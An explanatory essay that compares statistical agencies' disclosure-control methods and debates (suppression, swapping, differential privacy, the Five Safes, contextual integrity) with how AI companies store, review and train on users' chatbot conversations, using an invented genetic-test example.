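# What Statistical Agencies' Disclosure Control Record Teaches About Training AI on User Conversations

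## How chat conversations become training data, and what counts as disclosure

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods statistical agencies use to publish figures about a population while keeping confidential what any one person or business told them. Disclosure means learning something confidential about a particular person or business from what an agency has released. The US Census Bureau, which calls this work disclosure avoidance, is legally required to do it. Title 13 of the US Code forbids the bureau's officers from using census answers for anything but statistics, publishing anything that would let a reader identify an individual's answers, or letting anyone except sworn staff examine individual returns (Congressional Research Service, *Census Bureau Data*, 2025).

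Companies that run chatbots face a related problem. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the company sets by training the model on text. That text now includes what users type. These conversations are valuable because they show where the model fails and what people want from it, but many contain things the user would tell few other people. The company then gives the public access to the trained model, as a statistical agency gives the public its tables. How similar the two cases are depends on what happens to a conversation before the model is released.

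### One conversation, from storage to training

In an invented case, a woman tells a chatbot that a genetic test has found a harmful variant in her BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and asks what the result means. She never types her own name, but she mentions that her sister, Joan Pruitt, had surgery for ovarian cancer last spring, and she asks whether she has to report the result to her employer, Hallam Dental, a practice with six staff.

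The company's servers store the exchange under her account, together with data she did not type. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, this includes device identifiers, usage logs and a general location. Before storing the location, Google coarsens it to an area larger than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. Census statisticians use minimum population sizes in much the same way. But the rule applies only to the location field. Google acknowledges that if the woman or the reply mentions her town, the town stays in the stored text.

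Filtering comes next, and the companies describe it only in general terms. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it automatically separates chats from the user's ID, such as an email address, and uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". OpenAI commits to taking steps to reduce the personal information in its training datasets in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues examined the policies of six US developers in force in May 2025 and found that only Microsoft described removing specific items from chats, such as names, phone numbers and postal addresses.

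Such a filter would probably catch "Joan Pruitt", but it might well miss Hallam Dental, which is a business's name, not a person's. It would almost certainly leave in the gene, the sister's operation and the six staff, because the conversation is about them.

Some conversations then go to human readers. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to reviewers, some of whom work for outside service providers. It disconnects the chats from the user's account before the outside firms receive them, but this does not remove names from the text. The reviewers judge whether a reply was low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. A reviewer assigned this conversation would read the test result and might write a clearer explanation of it.

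What the training itself does with the conversation depends on which of several jobs the company gives it. The simplest is to serve as text to imitate. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), x₁, x₂ and so on, and training adjusts the parameters to make this sum smaller:

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it, so a smaller sum means better prediction of the text. If the company includes the user's words in the sum, it is training the model to predict that "Pruitt" follows "my sister, Joan". Pre-training, the first and largest stage, includes the whole text in the sum. In the later stage, post-training, developers commonly include only the replies, or replies that a reviewer has rewritten. The model is then trained to predict the sister's name only if the reply repeats it, which a sympathetic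 reply may well do.

A conversation can also supply a rating. The user clicks a thumbs up or thumbs down, or a paid annotator picks the better of two replies. A common technique uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score r. Training sets the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The company then trains the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. Joan Pruitt's name goes into the reward model, but the public never queries that model and the chatbot receives only a number from it, so her name has a less direct route to the public than when the chatbot is trained to imitate the conversation. The company still has to keep the full exchange, since a rating means little without it. Anthropic states in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the entire related conversation when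 a user clicks either thumb.

In reinforcement learning, the woman's question serves as the prompt. The model writes many replies to it, a reward model or other grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for reproducing the question. But its replies respond to the question's details, and if a reply that mentions Joan by name scores well, the model becomes somewhat more likely to write it.

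Users cannot tell which of these purposes their chats will serve. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared five chatbot services and found that providers put several practices under a single label such as "help improve". The label covers training future models, post-training, building classifiers that detect abuse, and ordinary product analytics. If the woman's only control is a switch with that label, she must accept or refuse all of these uses together, though they carry quite different risks for her sister.

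### What the companies do by default

King and colleagues reviewed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not address the matter. The researchers relied on a notice in the interface of its Nova chatbot, and their comparison table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". Anthropic had used chats only from people who opted in until it announced a change in August 2025. Christakis, working from documents and screens collected in February 2026, found training on by default in ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and xAI's Grok. The Chinese company DeepSeek reserved the right to train on chats and mentioned an opt-out, but Christakis found no clear description of where to find it.

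The companies' current pages mostly match this. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and Google trains on Gemini chats while the "Keep activity" setting is on. Microsoft lets consumer Copilot users opt out at any time. Meta lists interactions with its AI features among its training data and acknowledges that the data may include names and other details people provide in those interactions. King and colleagues found no clear way for Meta's users to opt out.

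Anthropic is harder to classify. Under its *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025), existing users had to choose a training setting by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude after that date, so the company describes training as something users allow. Christakis and the Stanford researchers both count it as on by default. Their description is more accurate, because if a user clicks through without changing the switch, their conversations go into the training data.

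OpenAI does not train on content from its business products or API unless the customer opts in, and King and colleagues found that enterprise services typically have the same exclusion. They describe a two-tier system in which paying organisations get privacy by default, while consumers have to seek it out.

Opting out also does not fully prevent a company from using a person's chats. At OpenAI, someone who has opted out and then clicks a thumbs up or down releases the entire conversation for possible training; Christakis found the same arrangement at Grok. Google's users can stop training by turning "Keep activity" off, but they then lose their saved chat history, and the setting does not stop Google from processing chats into anonymised data to improve its services. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models for its safety team, even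 if the user has opted out. Opting out also does not undo past training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that chats already used will remain in training runs in progress and in models the company has finished training.

Retention periods vary a good deal, and the exceptions often run longer than the rule.

| Chatbot | Ordinary consumer chats | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No fixed limit, according to King and colleagues; OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | De-identified chats can outlast deletion, as can chats needed for security or legal reasons; temporary chats may stay up to 30 days |
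| Gemini | 18 months unless the user changes it, according to Google | Chats that reviewers have read stay up to three years, even if the user deletes them; 72 hours for temporary chats |
| Claude | Up to five years, de-identified, if the user allows training; Christakis gives 30 days if not | Anthropic keeps flagged chats up to two years and their safety scores up to seven |
| Copilot | 18 months by default, according to Microsoft | The user can delete conversations sooner |
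| Meta AI | No fixed limit, according to King and colleagues | |

Private modes are the main counter-trend. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exclude temporary or incognito chats from training. Axios reported in *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* in August 2026 that Meta has begun to introduce an incognito mode in which its servers have access to the question only long enough to answer it. To use such a mode, the woman in the example would have to know about it and think of it before she typed.

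### Three kinds of disclosure

Agencies release data in two main forms, microdata and tables. A microdata file has one record per person, household or business. A record might give a woman's age, occupation, marital status and region, but not her name. A table gives totals, such as the number of women in each age group and occupation in a county. Tables describe groups, but a cell with a count of one describes a single person, and someone who has enough tables from the same data can sometimes reconstruct the records behind them.

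Stored conversations are microdata, with each chat as a record. But the records have no fixed columns, so a statistician cannot remove information about employers by dropping an "employer" column. A trained model is closer to a table, because millions of conversations shape the same set of parameters. Yet it can sometimes reproduce one person's words, which a table of counts cannot. An agency can also inspect every cell of a table before releasing it, whereas a company cannot read in advance everything its model will write.

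Statisticians distinguish three kinds of disclosure, and all of them apply to chats. Identity disclosure happens when someone links a record to a real person. In a census microdata file, a record might show a widowed veterinarian of 58 with five children, the only one in her region, and a neighbour who recognises her can then read the rest of the row. In the chat example, the woman's own name never appeared, so a filter could not have removed it, but a reader could look up Hallam Dental, find six people on its website and check which of them has a sister called Joan Pruitt.

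Attribute disclosure means learning a confidential fact about a particular person, and it can happen without anyone identifying that person's record. Suppose a table for one city block counts three residents over 70 and shows all three as Hispanic. Anyone who knows a man over 70 on the block can tell that the census recorded him as Hispanic, though not which of the three records is his. The chat equivalent would be a model that learns about Joan Pruitt's operation for ovarian cancer from a user's conversation and mentions it when a stranger asks about her. Joan, who is not the user, agreed to no terms of service and has no setting for opting out.

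Inferential disclosure occurs when released data let someone estimate a confidential value more accurately than before, though not with certainty. Published statistics on income by occupation, age and district let someone make a fair guess at what a particular plumber earns, whether or not that plumber answered the survey. In the chat, the woman's test result also reveals something about her family. If she inherited the variant from a parent, as is usual, a brother she never mentions has about an even chance of carrying it.

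Agencies do not try to eliminate inferential disclosure, because a statistic that supported no inferences would be useless. Likewise, a chatbot that has learned from many conversations and medical texts that BRCA1 variants run in families is working as intended, even though a stranger can use that knowledge to draw conclusions about the brother. A company can reasonably try to prevent the earlier step, in which the stranger learns this particular woman's result.

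### Where a conversation can reach someone new

The earliest exposure is to company staff and contractors. OpenAI allows authorised staff and service providers to see user content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It monitors and logs this access. Practice elsewhere has been looser. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) relayed Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers who reviewed Meta's AI chats. They reported seeing real names, phone numbers and email addresses, and said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. Meta replied that it intentionally limits the personal information contractors see, though it permits some access in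 projects on personalisation. Interviews with four workers cannot establish how often this happens. But King and colleagues note that the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they obtained, which is identity disclosure in the strict sense.

Statistical agencies also have people who see the original answers, and wrongful disclosure by them can be a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, census staff take a lifetime oath of confidentiality, private workers the bureau brings in temporarily must swear to the same confidentiality, and wrongful disclosure can bring up to five years in prison. A person who reviews chats is normally bound by a contract and company policy. Statistical methods such as swapping or adding noise offer little protection here, because someone still has to handle the original answers.

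A second exposure arises if the stored text leaves the company's control through a theft, a careless transfer or a deliberate release. This is the nearest thing to publishing microdata, and it is just as hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied. King and colleagues describe how OpenAI made chats that users had shared with others available for search engines to index, and withdrew the feature after public protest. Amazon did the same with shared Nova chats, with the user's name removed. Users had chosen to share those conversations, and they were not a training set, but they show how easily a stored chat can become public. Longer retention makes this exposure worse because it leaves more text for a thief to take.

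At the third point, the released model, strangers see only what the model writes in answer to their questions, and the companies protect users by training the model to withhold personal information. Meta stated in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it tuned its models to limit the chance of one person's private information appearing in replies to other people. Anthropic trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training, even when a user asks for it. OpenAI states in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it removes duplicate content to lower the risk of repetition, and maintains that its models keep no copies of the data they trained on. That last claim is true of how the parameters work, but Christakis points to findings that commercial models can reproduce thousands of words of their training text. A model that can recite a passage discloses it, whether or not it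 stores a copy.

Training a model to refuse to reveal a personal detail doesn't stop a reviewer from reading it or a thief from stealing it, and an oath of secrecy binds only the reviewer. Removing the detail before storage would protect against all three kinds of disclosure, but the company would have less to learn from.

### The US record in outline

The Census Bureau has changed its main protection for published census tables several times. For the 1970 and 1980 censuses, it used suppression, withholding tables or cells that described too few people. From 1990 to 2010, it used swapping, exchanging attributes, usually location, between similar households before making the tables. For 2020, it adopted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any released result, and added random noise to its counts to stay within that limit. In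 2026, new rules at the bureau banned noise infusion, which means changing data or totals by random amounts. The rules define the term broadly enough to include swapping, so the ban covers the main protection used in every census from 1990 to 2020.

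## Four views of what AI companies should learn from statistical agencies

Statisticians, economists and computer scientists still disagree about why the Census Bureau replaced its older methods, and whether it needed to. Two positions that an AI company could take towards its users' conversations come from that debate. A third comes from the people who run secure research facilities for official data, many of them in Britain. The fourth comes from the philosophy of privacy, and computer scientists have applied it directly to language models. Proponents of the first three wrote mainly about official statistics, so most of the advice they would give a chatbot company has to be inferred from their premises.

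### A mathematical guarantee, because ad hoc protection fails

Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who helped invent differential privacy, and John Abowd, the Census Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted the method, start from the premise that every published figure reveals some confidential information. The amount may be trivial, but it adds up. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, put the output of the 2010 census at about 150 billion statistics, including the zeros in empty tables. These came from about 1.5 billion distinct facts, so the bureau published roughly a hundred statistics for every fact it collected.

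Figures that look harmless individually can reveal information about a single business when combined. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), which many colleagues co-signed, protests the Commerce Department's ban on noise infusion. It describes a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency will not publish a figure for a single business, so it publishes total employment in beer-related businesses for each town, and total employment in brewing and in bottling for the county.

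Suppose those totals are 17 for North Bend, 29 for South Bend, 32 for brewing and 14 for bottling. Many combinations of staffing levels would fit these totals. But suppose the agency also publishes a total of 21 for publicly owned firms, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler. North Bend minus bottling plus publicly owned is 17 − 14 + 21 = 24, which is twice the staff of the North Bend brewery. Anyone can then work out that the brewery employs 12 people, even though every total covers at least two businesses.

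Agencies also cannot foresee what outsiders will know. A published table stays fixed while commercial databases and computing power keep growing. Abowd and Hawes call the conventional methods "too fragile" for these conditions, citing the bureau's own history. The bureau gave up suppression for the 1990 census partly because users disliked the gaps and partly because its staff had concluded that suppression did not fully prevent reidentification, which means attaching a real identity to a record without a name. In 2010, when it used swapping, the bureau published tables for census blocks that averaged 29 people, but its microdata would not name an area of fewer than 100,000. This made sense only if tables were inherently safer than records, an assumption Abowd and Hawes call "provably false".

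They find a parallel in medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had let researchers publish summary statistics from studies of patients' genomes because it assumed that a summary of many people hid each individual. In 2008 biostatisticians showed that someone who already had a person's genome could tell from the summary whether that person was in the patient group, and so whether they had the disease. The NIH restricted access within weeks. The equivalent attack on a language model is membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training set.

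Differential privacy appeals to this camp because its limit on privacy loss holds whatever an attacker knows or later finds out. They also defend it on practical grounds. Desfontaines argued in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (June 2026) that the bureau chose the method because it kept the statistics most useful among the options that stopped the attack the bureau feared, not because of its mathematics. In *How the US Census Is Balancing Data Needs and Privacy*, Abowd told the Oliver Wyman Forum that engineers work out the best accuracy available at each level of privacy loss, and senior officials choose which combination to use.

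None of these works discusses chatbots, but their argument applies to them with little change. A company cannot count its published figures as an agency can, because its model answers any number of questions from strangers. A company that accepted the argument would train on conversations only with an algorithm that satisfies differential privacy. It would limit the privacy loss for everything one user has written, since a limit for single messages would leave the rest of a conversation exposed, and it would add up the loss over successive models trained on the same chats. Its executives would choose and publish epsilon, the number that sets the strength of the guarantee (smaller means stronger). The woman who asked about her BRCA1 result could then know that the model would be almost as likely to give any particular answer if she had written nothing.

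The case would be weaker if a guarantee strong enough to be meaningful ruined the model, or if companies under commercial pressure loosened the privacy parameter while still calling the method differential privacy. The guarantee also covers only a small part of a conversation's path. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) points out that differential privacy describes how someone produced the released information. It places no condition on who receives the information or on what terms, so it does nothing about a contractor who reads the original chat. Even the genome case is an awkward precedent, because the institutes first responded by requiring patients' consent for public release and restricting access to everything else, and the mathematical solution came later.

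### Protection in proportion to measured risk

Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, start instead from the fact that nobody has documented a case of someone identifying a real person from the published tables of a US census. They argue that the simulated attack the Census Bureau used to justify its change of method consisted largely of random matches, and that the bureau committed itself in 2017 and kept going as evidence of damage came in. The 2020 tables include blocks with children and no adults, and blocks that lie entirely under water. Data users objected to the bureau's trial versions, and it raised epsilon in steps from 4.2 to 39.91. Muralidhar and Ruggles conclude that the published tables offer "neither privacy nor accuracy".

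The theory behind this position comes mostly from economists. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing data privacy and usability in the federal statistical system*, ask which risk a person should care about. Their answer is the total chance that an intruder ends up knowing that person's secret, which they call absolute disclosure risk. They write it using Bayes' theorem:

Pr(J = j, Yⱼ | D*, A) = [Pr(D* | J = j, Yⱼ, A) / Pr(D* | A)] × Pr(J = j, Yⱼ | A)

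A is what the intruder already has, and D* is what the agency releases. J is a person in the intruder's files, j is a record in the release, and Yⱼ is the confidential value in that record. The last term is the intruder's chance, before the release, of matching the person to the right record and guessing the right value. The ratio in square brackets is the factor by which the release changes that chance. Differential privacy limits the ratio, and Hotz and colleagues object that knowing this limit is not enough to judge the product.

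Suppose a stranger and a colleague at Hallam Dental might each learn the woman's test result from a chatbot. The stranger has a one in a million chance of guessing it correctly beforehand, and the released model raises this to one in 100,000. The colleague, who knows about the sister's cancer, already puts the chance at 30 per cent, and the model raises it to 60. A rule that allowed at most a threefold change would forbid the stranger's tenfold gain, which hardly matters, and permit the colleague's twofold gain, which matters a great deal. Hotz and colleagues make the same point with illness. Someone with a tiny risk of dying from a condition need not worry much if that risk doubles, while a person at high risk will care about a small increase.

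Hotz and colleagues want agencies to treat protection like any other public policy, weighing benefits against costs. An agency would estimate the value of the research and decisions that a protective method would spoil, and compare that loss with the reduction in risk. They therefore dislike fixed privacy budgets, under which an agency that has used up its budget must refuse the next request, however valuable the answer. They recommend that agencies judge every method by absolute risk, and that researchers study the harm to research much more closely before differential privacy or synthetic data (artificial records generated from a statistical model of the real ones) comes into wide use. They also suggest wider use of the fines and loss of access that researchers with restricted data already face, to discourage attacks.

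Hotz and colleagues write only about federal statistics, and they leave out even business data. A company applying their reasoning to chat logs would list the people likely to try to extract users' information from its model, such as a bored stranger, an abusive former partner or an insurer, and estimate what each already knows. Its testers would then play those roles and try to extract it. The company would remove whatever they extracted and leave the rest of the conversation alone, including the medical detail that makes it worth learning from. It would stop adding protections once the loss in quality from the next one outweighed the harm it prevented.

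Much depends on whether anyone can make those estimates. Hotz and colleagues concede that traditional methods are vulnerable and that an intruder's knowledge is hard to establish, but they deny that this difficulty justifies measuring the wrong thing. Following other statisticians, they favour testing under a wide range of assumptions about the intruder. This is sound advice for a table, but a company releasing a model would have to guess what strangers will know, and what tools they will have, for as long as copies of the model exist. The lack of a documented victim is also weaker evidence than it looks, since an attacker has no reason to announce a success and the victim may never learn how the secret got out.

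Hotz and colleagues weigh benefits and risks for a whole society, which both gains from good statistics and bears the risk of disclosure. A company gets much of the benefit of a better chatbot, while Joan Pruitt, who may never have used it, bears some of the risk. A company that weighed only its own gains and losses would not be following their method.

The bureau's side has not accepted absolute risk as the right measure, and the dispute remains open. In 2024 Hotz's group and Muralidhar's group each published a letter criticising how the bureau's researchers define disclosure risk. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Muralidhar et al., Kenny et al., and Hotz et al*, credited outside feedback with improving the 2020 system but did not address how risk should be measured.

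### Control over people, settings and outputs

The Five Safes framework began in 2003 as a way of explaining a new secure laboratory to the board of the UK's Office for National Statistics. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton (2016), in *Five Safes*, set out five questions for anyone who lets others use confidential data:

- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use?
- Safe people: will the users behave properly?
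- Safe settings: does the place of access prevent misuse?
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves reveal?
- Safe outputs: do the results disclose anything?

An arrangement can be more or less safe on each count. The data owner answers the questions separately and then judges the answers together. Strict control in one area can make up for looser control in another.

Bailie and Gong note that confidential data are often released twice, first in detail to a few people and then as results to everyone. This distinction makes the framework easier to apply to a company. A chatbot company first gives conversations to engineers, reviewers and training jobs, and later releases a model trained on them to the public. Desai and colleagues expected their arguments to hold for private data owners and for unstructured material such as interviews. But they had in mind researchers who analyse data,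 so applying their arguments to a training pipeline is partly an inference.

Under the "safe projects" test, a data owner can choose how closely to check a proposed use, from not at all to expert scrutiny. Ritchie and Tava, in *'Five Safes' or 'One Plus Four Safes'?*, include public benefit in the test. An AI company applying it would have to approve each use of its chats separately. Teaching the next model to explain genetic tests better might pass, while product analytics on the same conversation might not. A single "help improve" switch would not be enough, because it gives a reviewer no particular project to judge.

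On safe people, Desai and colleagues report that most breaches by academic users are mistakes, and that the next largest group are deliberate shortcuts by researchers who find a rule inconvenient. They knew of no agency that had ever brought a criminal case against a researcher, so threats of prosecution have little force. Users take loss of access or funding much more seriously. Seniority is a poor guide to trustworthiness, and clicking to accept a long document is very weak evidence of it. The most effective measure is training that brings users to share the data owner's aims. For the contractors who read chats, this would mean proper instruction and a real prospect of losing the work. A confidentiality clause alone might achieve little.

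Safe settings range from a supervised room to no control at all. In between are systems that let a researcher work on data remotely but not download them, and that log every action. Procedures matter as much as equipment. Desai and colleagues describe a project that had to destroy every copy of a file at the end, including backups. Its staff uploaded the file each working day and deleted it before the overnight backup. A company that promises to delete chats has the same problem of removing every copy, on a far larger scale.

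Safe outputs means checking results before releasing them. An agency can apply fixed rules, such as requiring at least ten people behind every number in a table, or it can train checkers to start from rules and depart from them when the context calls for it. Desai and colleagues recommend trained judgment for research, and something closer to fixed rules for an agency's own mass-produced tables. The output of a training pipeline is the model, so a company would have to test the model for personal details before release.

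Safe data is the least important control in the framework, which is its largest departure from the statisticians' tradition. The other controls all take money or effort, but removing detail from the data reduces what anyone can learn from them. Desai and colleagues therefore treat it as a residual adjustment that an owner makes once the other controls are in place. They expect that interviews and personal narratives cannot be anonymised without destroying their value, and recommend treating such material as a management problem. This is attractive for a company with chat logs, which could keep the gene, the operation and the six staff in the woman's conversation and restrict who saw it, where and for what purpose.

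The difficulty comes when a company releases the model. In Bailie and Gong's rough ratings of the ways agencies share data, an agency that publishes openly has very little control over projects and settings, so it must rely almost entirely on its control over outputs. A company that offers a public chatbot is in the same position. Desai and colleagues themselves write that hostile use of an agency's data is a serious concern only where access over the internet is unrestricted, and anyone can open an account with a chatbot.

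Checking outputs is also the control that transfers worst to AI. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reports that secure facilities where researchers analyse sensitive data, such as health records, had no mature process for checking trained models. They relied on manual inspection, although a model can be unsafe even when a checker sees nothing disclosive in it. The same community has since begun to build tools. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents a software package called SACRO-ML and argues for assessing risk before training as well as after, to avoid spending money on a model that would fail the check. These tools come from facilities where staff can refuse to release a researcher's model, and refusing is harder when the organisation's income depends on the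 model.

Culnane and colleagues (2020), in *Not fit for Purpose*, reject the framework. They argue that the five controls depend on one another, so one weak point can undermine the rest, and they want the rigour of security engineering and cryptography instead. Bailie and Gong suggest that this criticism loses some of its force if one reads the framework as a list of conditions for appropriate sharing and doesn't add the scores into a total risk. They also find that the Five Safes is a self-assessment that takes for granted the organisation's right to hold and share the data. This gap matters more for companies, because their right to use the chats is in dispute, while a national agency has a statute behind it.

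### A use that fits the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum starts from that right. Under her theory of contextual integrity, information always moves within some social setting, and privacy is preserved if it moves according to that setting's legitimate norms. Five features describe any movement of information: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it passes. Nissenbaum calls these conditions transmission principles, and they include confidentiality, consent and payment. Changing any one of the five features can turn a proper exchange into a violation. A patient's test result can go to her doctor in confidence, but sending it to her employer breaks the norm, even if it is accurate and nobody hacked anything.

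In the example, the information is about the woman, her sister and, by implication, her brother. She sends it to a chatbot on the condition, as she probably understands it, that she gets an answer. Training expands the possible recipients to everyone who will ever use the model and replaces that condition with one she may not have noticed. For a census respondent, by contrast, the law sets the purpose before the question is asked and forbids any other. On this view, the agencies' main lesson for a company is to tell people the purpose first and keep to it, which has little to do with noise or swapping. This lesson is an inference, because the researchers who applied Nissenbaum's theory to language models did not discuss census bureaus.

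Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that a model preserves privacy only if it reveals secrets in the right contexts and to the right people. Its developer would have to know in which settings someone may share a secret, which words convey it, and who already knows it. They find that all three are hard to establish from text.

In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of her children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. If a company deletes every message Alice wrote, Bob's reply still reveals her divorce. If it deletes the whole exchange between Alice and Bob, Bob's message to Charlie remains, in a conversation Alice never joined. A filter can search for card numbers by their fixed format, but news of a divorce has no such format, and the filter would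 have to infer the divorce from the custody question to recognize that the question is sensitive.

Brown and colleagues use the same example to argue against differential privacy. Differential privacy protects a record, and somebody must decide what counts as a record. Even if a record covers everything one user wrote, Alice's secret is also in Bob's text. When k people have written about the same secret, the guarantee for all of them together weakens from ε to kε. Suppose the woman, her brother and Joan's husband all ask the same chatbot about Joan's cancer. With ε = 1, any one person's words can change the probability of a given output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. For all three together, the limit is e³, about 20.

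Sharing a secret widely does not necessarily make it less confidential. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, a leak of offshore financial records that remained confidential while more than 300 journalists worked on it for about a year before publication. By the same reasoning, removing duplicate text from a training set would not reliably protect a secret that many people had described in their own words.

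Brown and colleagues conclude that users mostly could not give informed consent to training, even if a messaging service explained the training, let people opt in and let them mark individual messages as usable. Even experts only partly understand how much a model memorises, that is, stores closely enough to reproduce. A user also cannot consent for other people, so the woman can release her own test result but not information about Joan's operation. Contextual integrity itself allows consent to make a use legitimate, so a less strict follower of Nissenbaum could accept a clear opt-in for each purpose. Anthropic's earlier opt-in policy came closer to this than today's usual defaults.

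Brown and colleagues go further and argue that developers should train public models only on text that people wrote for the public, and use a user's own messages only to adapt a model that only that user will run. They do not count everything on the open web as written for the public, since it includes leaked emails, other people's addresses posted with hostile intent, and remarks meant for a few friends. One person had posted contact details on a software-sharing site so that other developers could get in touch, and a language model later reproduced them for researchers. A company that stopped training on chats but kept scraping the web would still fall short of this standard.

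The setting of a conversation matters even when names are removed. The Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, acknowledged sharing data from its conversations to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. Brown and colleagues treat the sharing itself as the violation. People in distress had written to a counsellor, and removing their names could not turn that into agreement to help improve customer service.

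Some of Brown and colleagues' argument is out of date. They wrote in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and relied on evidence that models could not understand context. A current model would have little trouble connecting a question about custody with a divorce, so filters built on such models should catch much more than the ones they had in mind. Their other point does not depend on what models can do. The text often lacks the facts that make a remark sensitive, such as who else knows, and then even a careful human reader could not tell whether it is sensitive.

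The larger problems are practical. A company that followed Brown and colleagues strictly would lose the best evidence of where its model fails its users, and would have to pay volunteers or staff to write substitutes. Contextual integrity is also hard to apply where norms are unsettled. Bailie and Gong observe that it relies heavily on transmission principles, which people seldom write down, and that it assumes one can say whom the information is about, which is difficult for the contents of a large language model. A company might argue that people who keep using a chatbot after reading its terms have accepted a new norm. Researchers can test this claim by describing specific uses to people in surveys and asking which are acceptable, as studies of contextual integrity already do. If most users, told exactly what happens to their chats, called it appropriate, the objection to training on them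 would be much weaker, except when made on behalf of people like Joan.

### Where the four views part

Dwork and Hotz disagree partly about the burden of proof. Muralidhar and Ruggles take the absence of a known victim as evidence that the risk was small, while Dwork and Abowd regard a demonstrated weakness as reason enough to act. The risk is easier to measure for chatbots than for the census, because researchers can attack a model and count what they extract. If strangers can easily extract individual conversations, the measured risk supports a strong guarantee, and the two camps are left to argue about how much model quality to give up for it. If models rarely reproduce any one user's words, and the noise needed for a meaningful epsilon makes them much worse, Hotz's reasoning would support ordinary filtering and testing.

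The four views also differ in how much they depend on the older techniques working on text. The case for proportionate protection relies on them, since a company would use filtering and coarsening in place of a guarantee. Desai and colleagues can accept that anonymising a conversation fails, because they planned for it. Dwork and Brown both expect it to fail, but Dwork would protect the result of the computation, while Brown would keep the conversation out of the computation.

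The four views also differ on whose information a conversation contains. A guarantee for each user treats the woman's chat as hers. Hotz's measure can include Joan if the company thinks to count her among the people at risk. Bailie and Gong note that an assessment under the Five Safes can go ahead without settling who the subjects are. That is convenient for a company training a model, but it leaves Joan dependent on whoever does the assessment. Brown and colleagues would give everyone who shares the secret a say, though it is hard to see how a service with hundreds of millions of users could arrange that.

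No experiment can settle whether good protection makes up for missing permission. Suppose a company had a model from which nobody could ever learn anything about any user, and no person had read the chats used to train it. Hotz would have no harm left to weigh, and Dwork's guarantee would be perfect. Desai and colleagues would still ask whether the project was appropriate. Brown and colleagues give two standards that conflict in this case. The model would meet their first standard, that a user's data never appear and cannot be inferred outside the context the user expected. But they also hold that training a public model on text never meant for the public violates the writer's expectations, whatever the model outputs.

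The four views also differ on who should decide how much privacy risk to accept, and how. Abowd gives the choice of epsilon to senior officials, Hotz and colleagues want a calculation of social welfare, and Desai and colleagues leave the judgment to the data owner. All three assume an institution that acts for the public under a law it did not write. A company's executives answer to investors and write the terms of service themselves, so the same arrangements could lead to different choices about how much risk users should bear.

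## Do the agencies' older methods work on conversation text?

Hotz and colleagues recommend that a data owner reduce risk in proportion to its size. The agencies built their tools for doing so around tables and files with one column per question. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the Department of Commerce order that banned noise infusion, directs the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to return to two of the oldest tools, with coarsening preferred and suppression kept as a last resort. Whether any of these tools would protect a chatbot's users depends on what kind of data each one requires.

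### Thresholds and suppression

The Census Bureau has usually refused to publish a count of one or two people. *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance at the U.S. Census Bureau* (McKenna and Haubach, 2019) explains why. A person who is alone in a table cell can find themselves there, and if a cell holds two people, either can subtract themselves and perhaps recognise the other. In 2019 the bureau was considering raising the minimum from three to five.

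Suppose the minimum is five, and a table counts the women in two districts who carry a harmful BRCA1 variant:

| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| South | 9 | 7 | 14 | 30 |
| Total | 21 | 12 | 17 | 50 |

The 3 is too small to publish. If the agency hides only that cell, a reader can recover it from the row total: 20 − 12 − 5 = 3. If the agency also hides the 5, the row shows only that the two cells add up to 8, but the reader can still recover the 3 from its column total, as 17 − 14. So the agency must also hide the 7 and the 14 in the row below. If t is the protected count, the other three hidden cells are 8 − t, 4 + t and 17 − t, and t can be anything from 0 to 8. The agency has hidden four of the table's six counts to protect one. *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, a history of the bureau's practice up to 2002, gives four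 as the minimum for any two-way table that keeps its totals.

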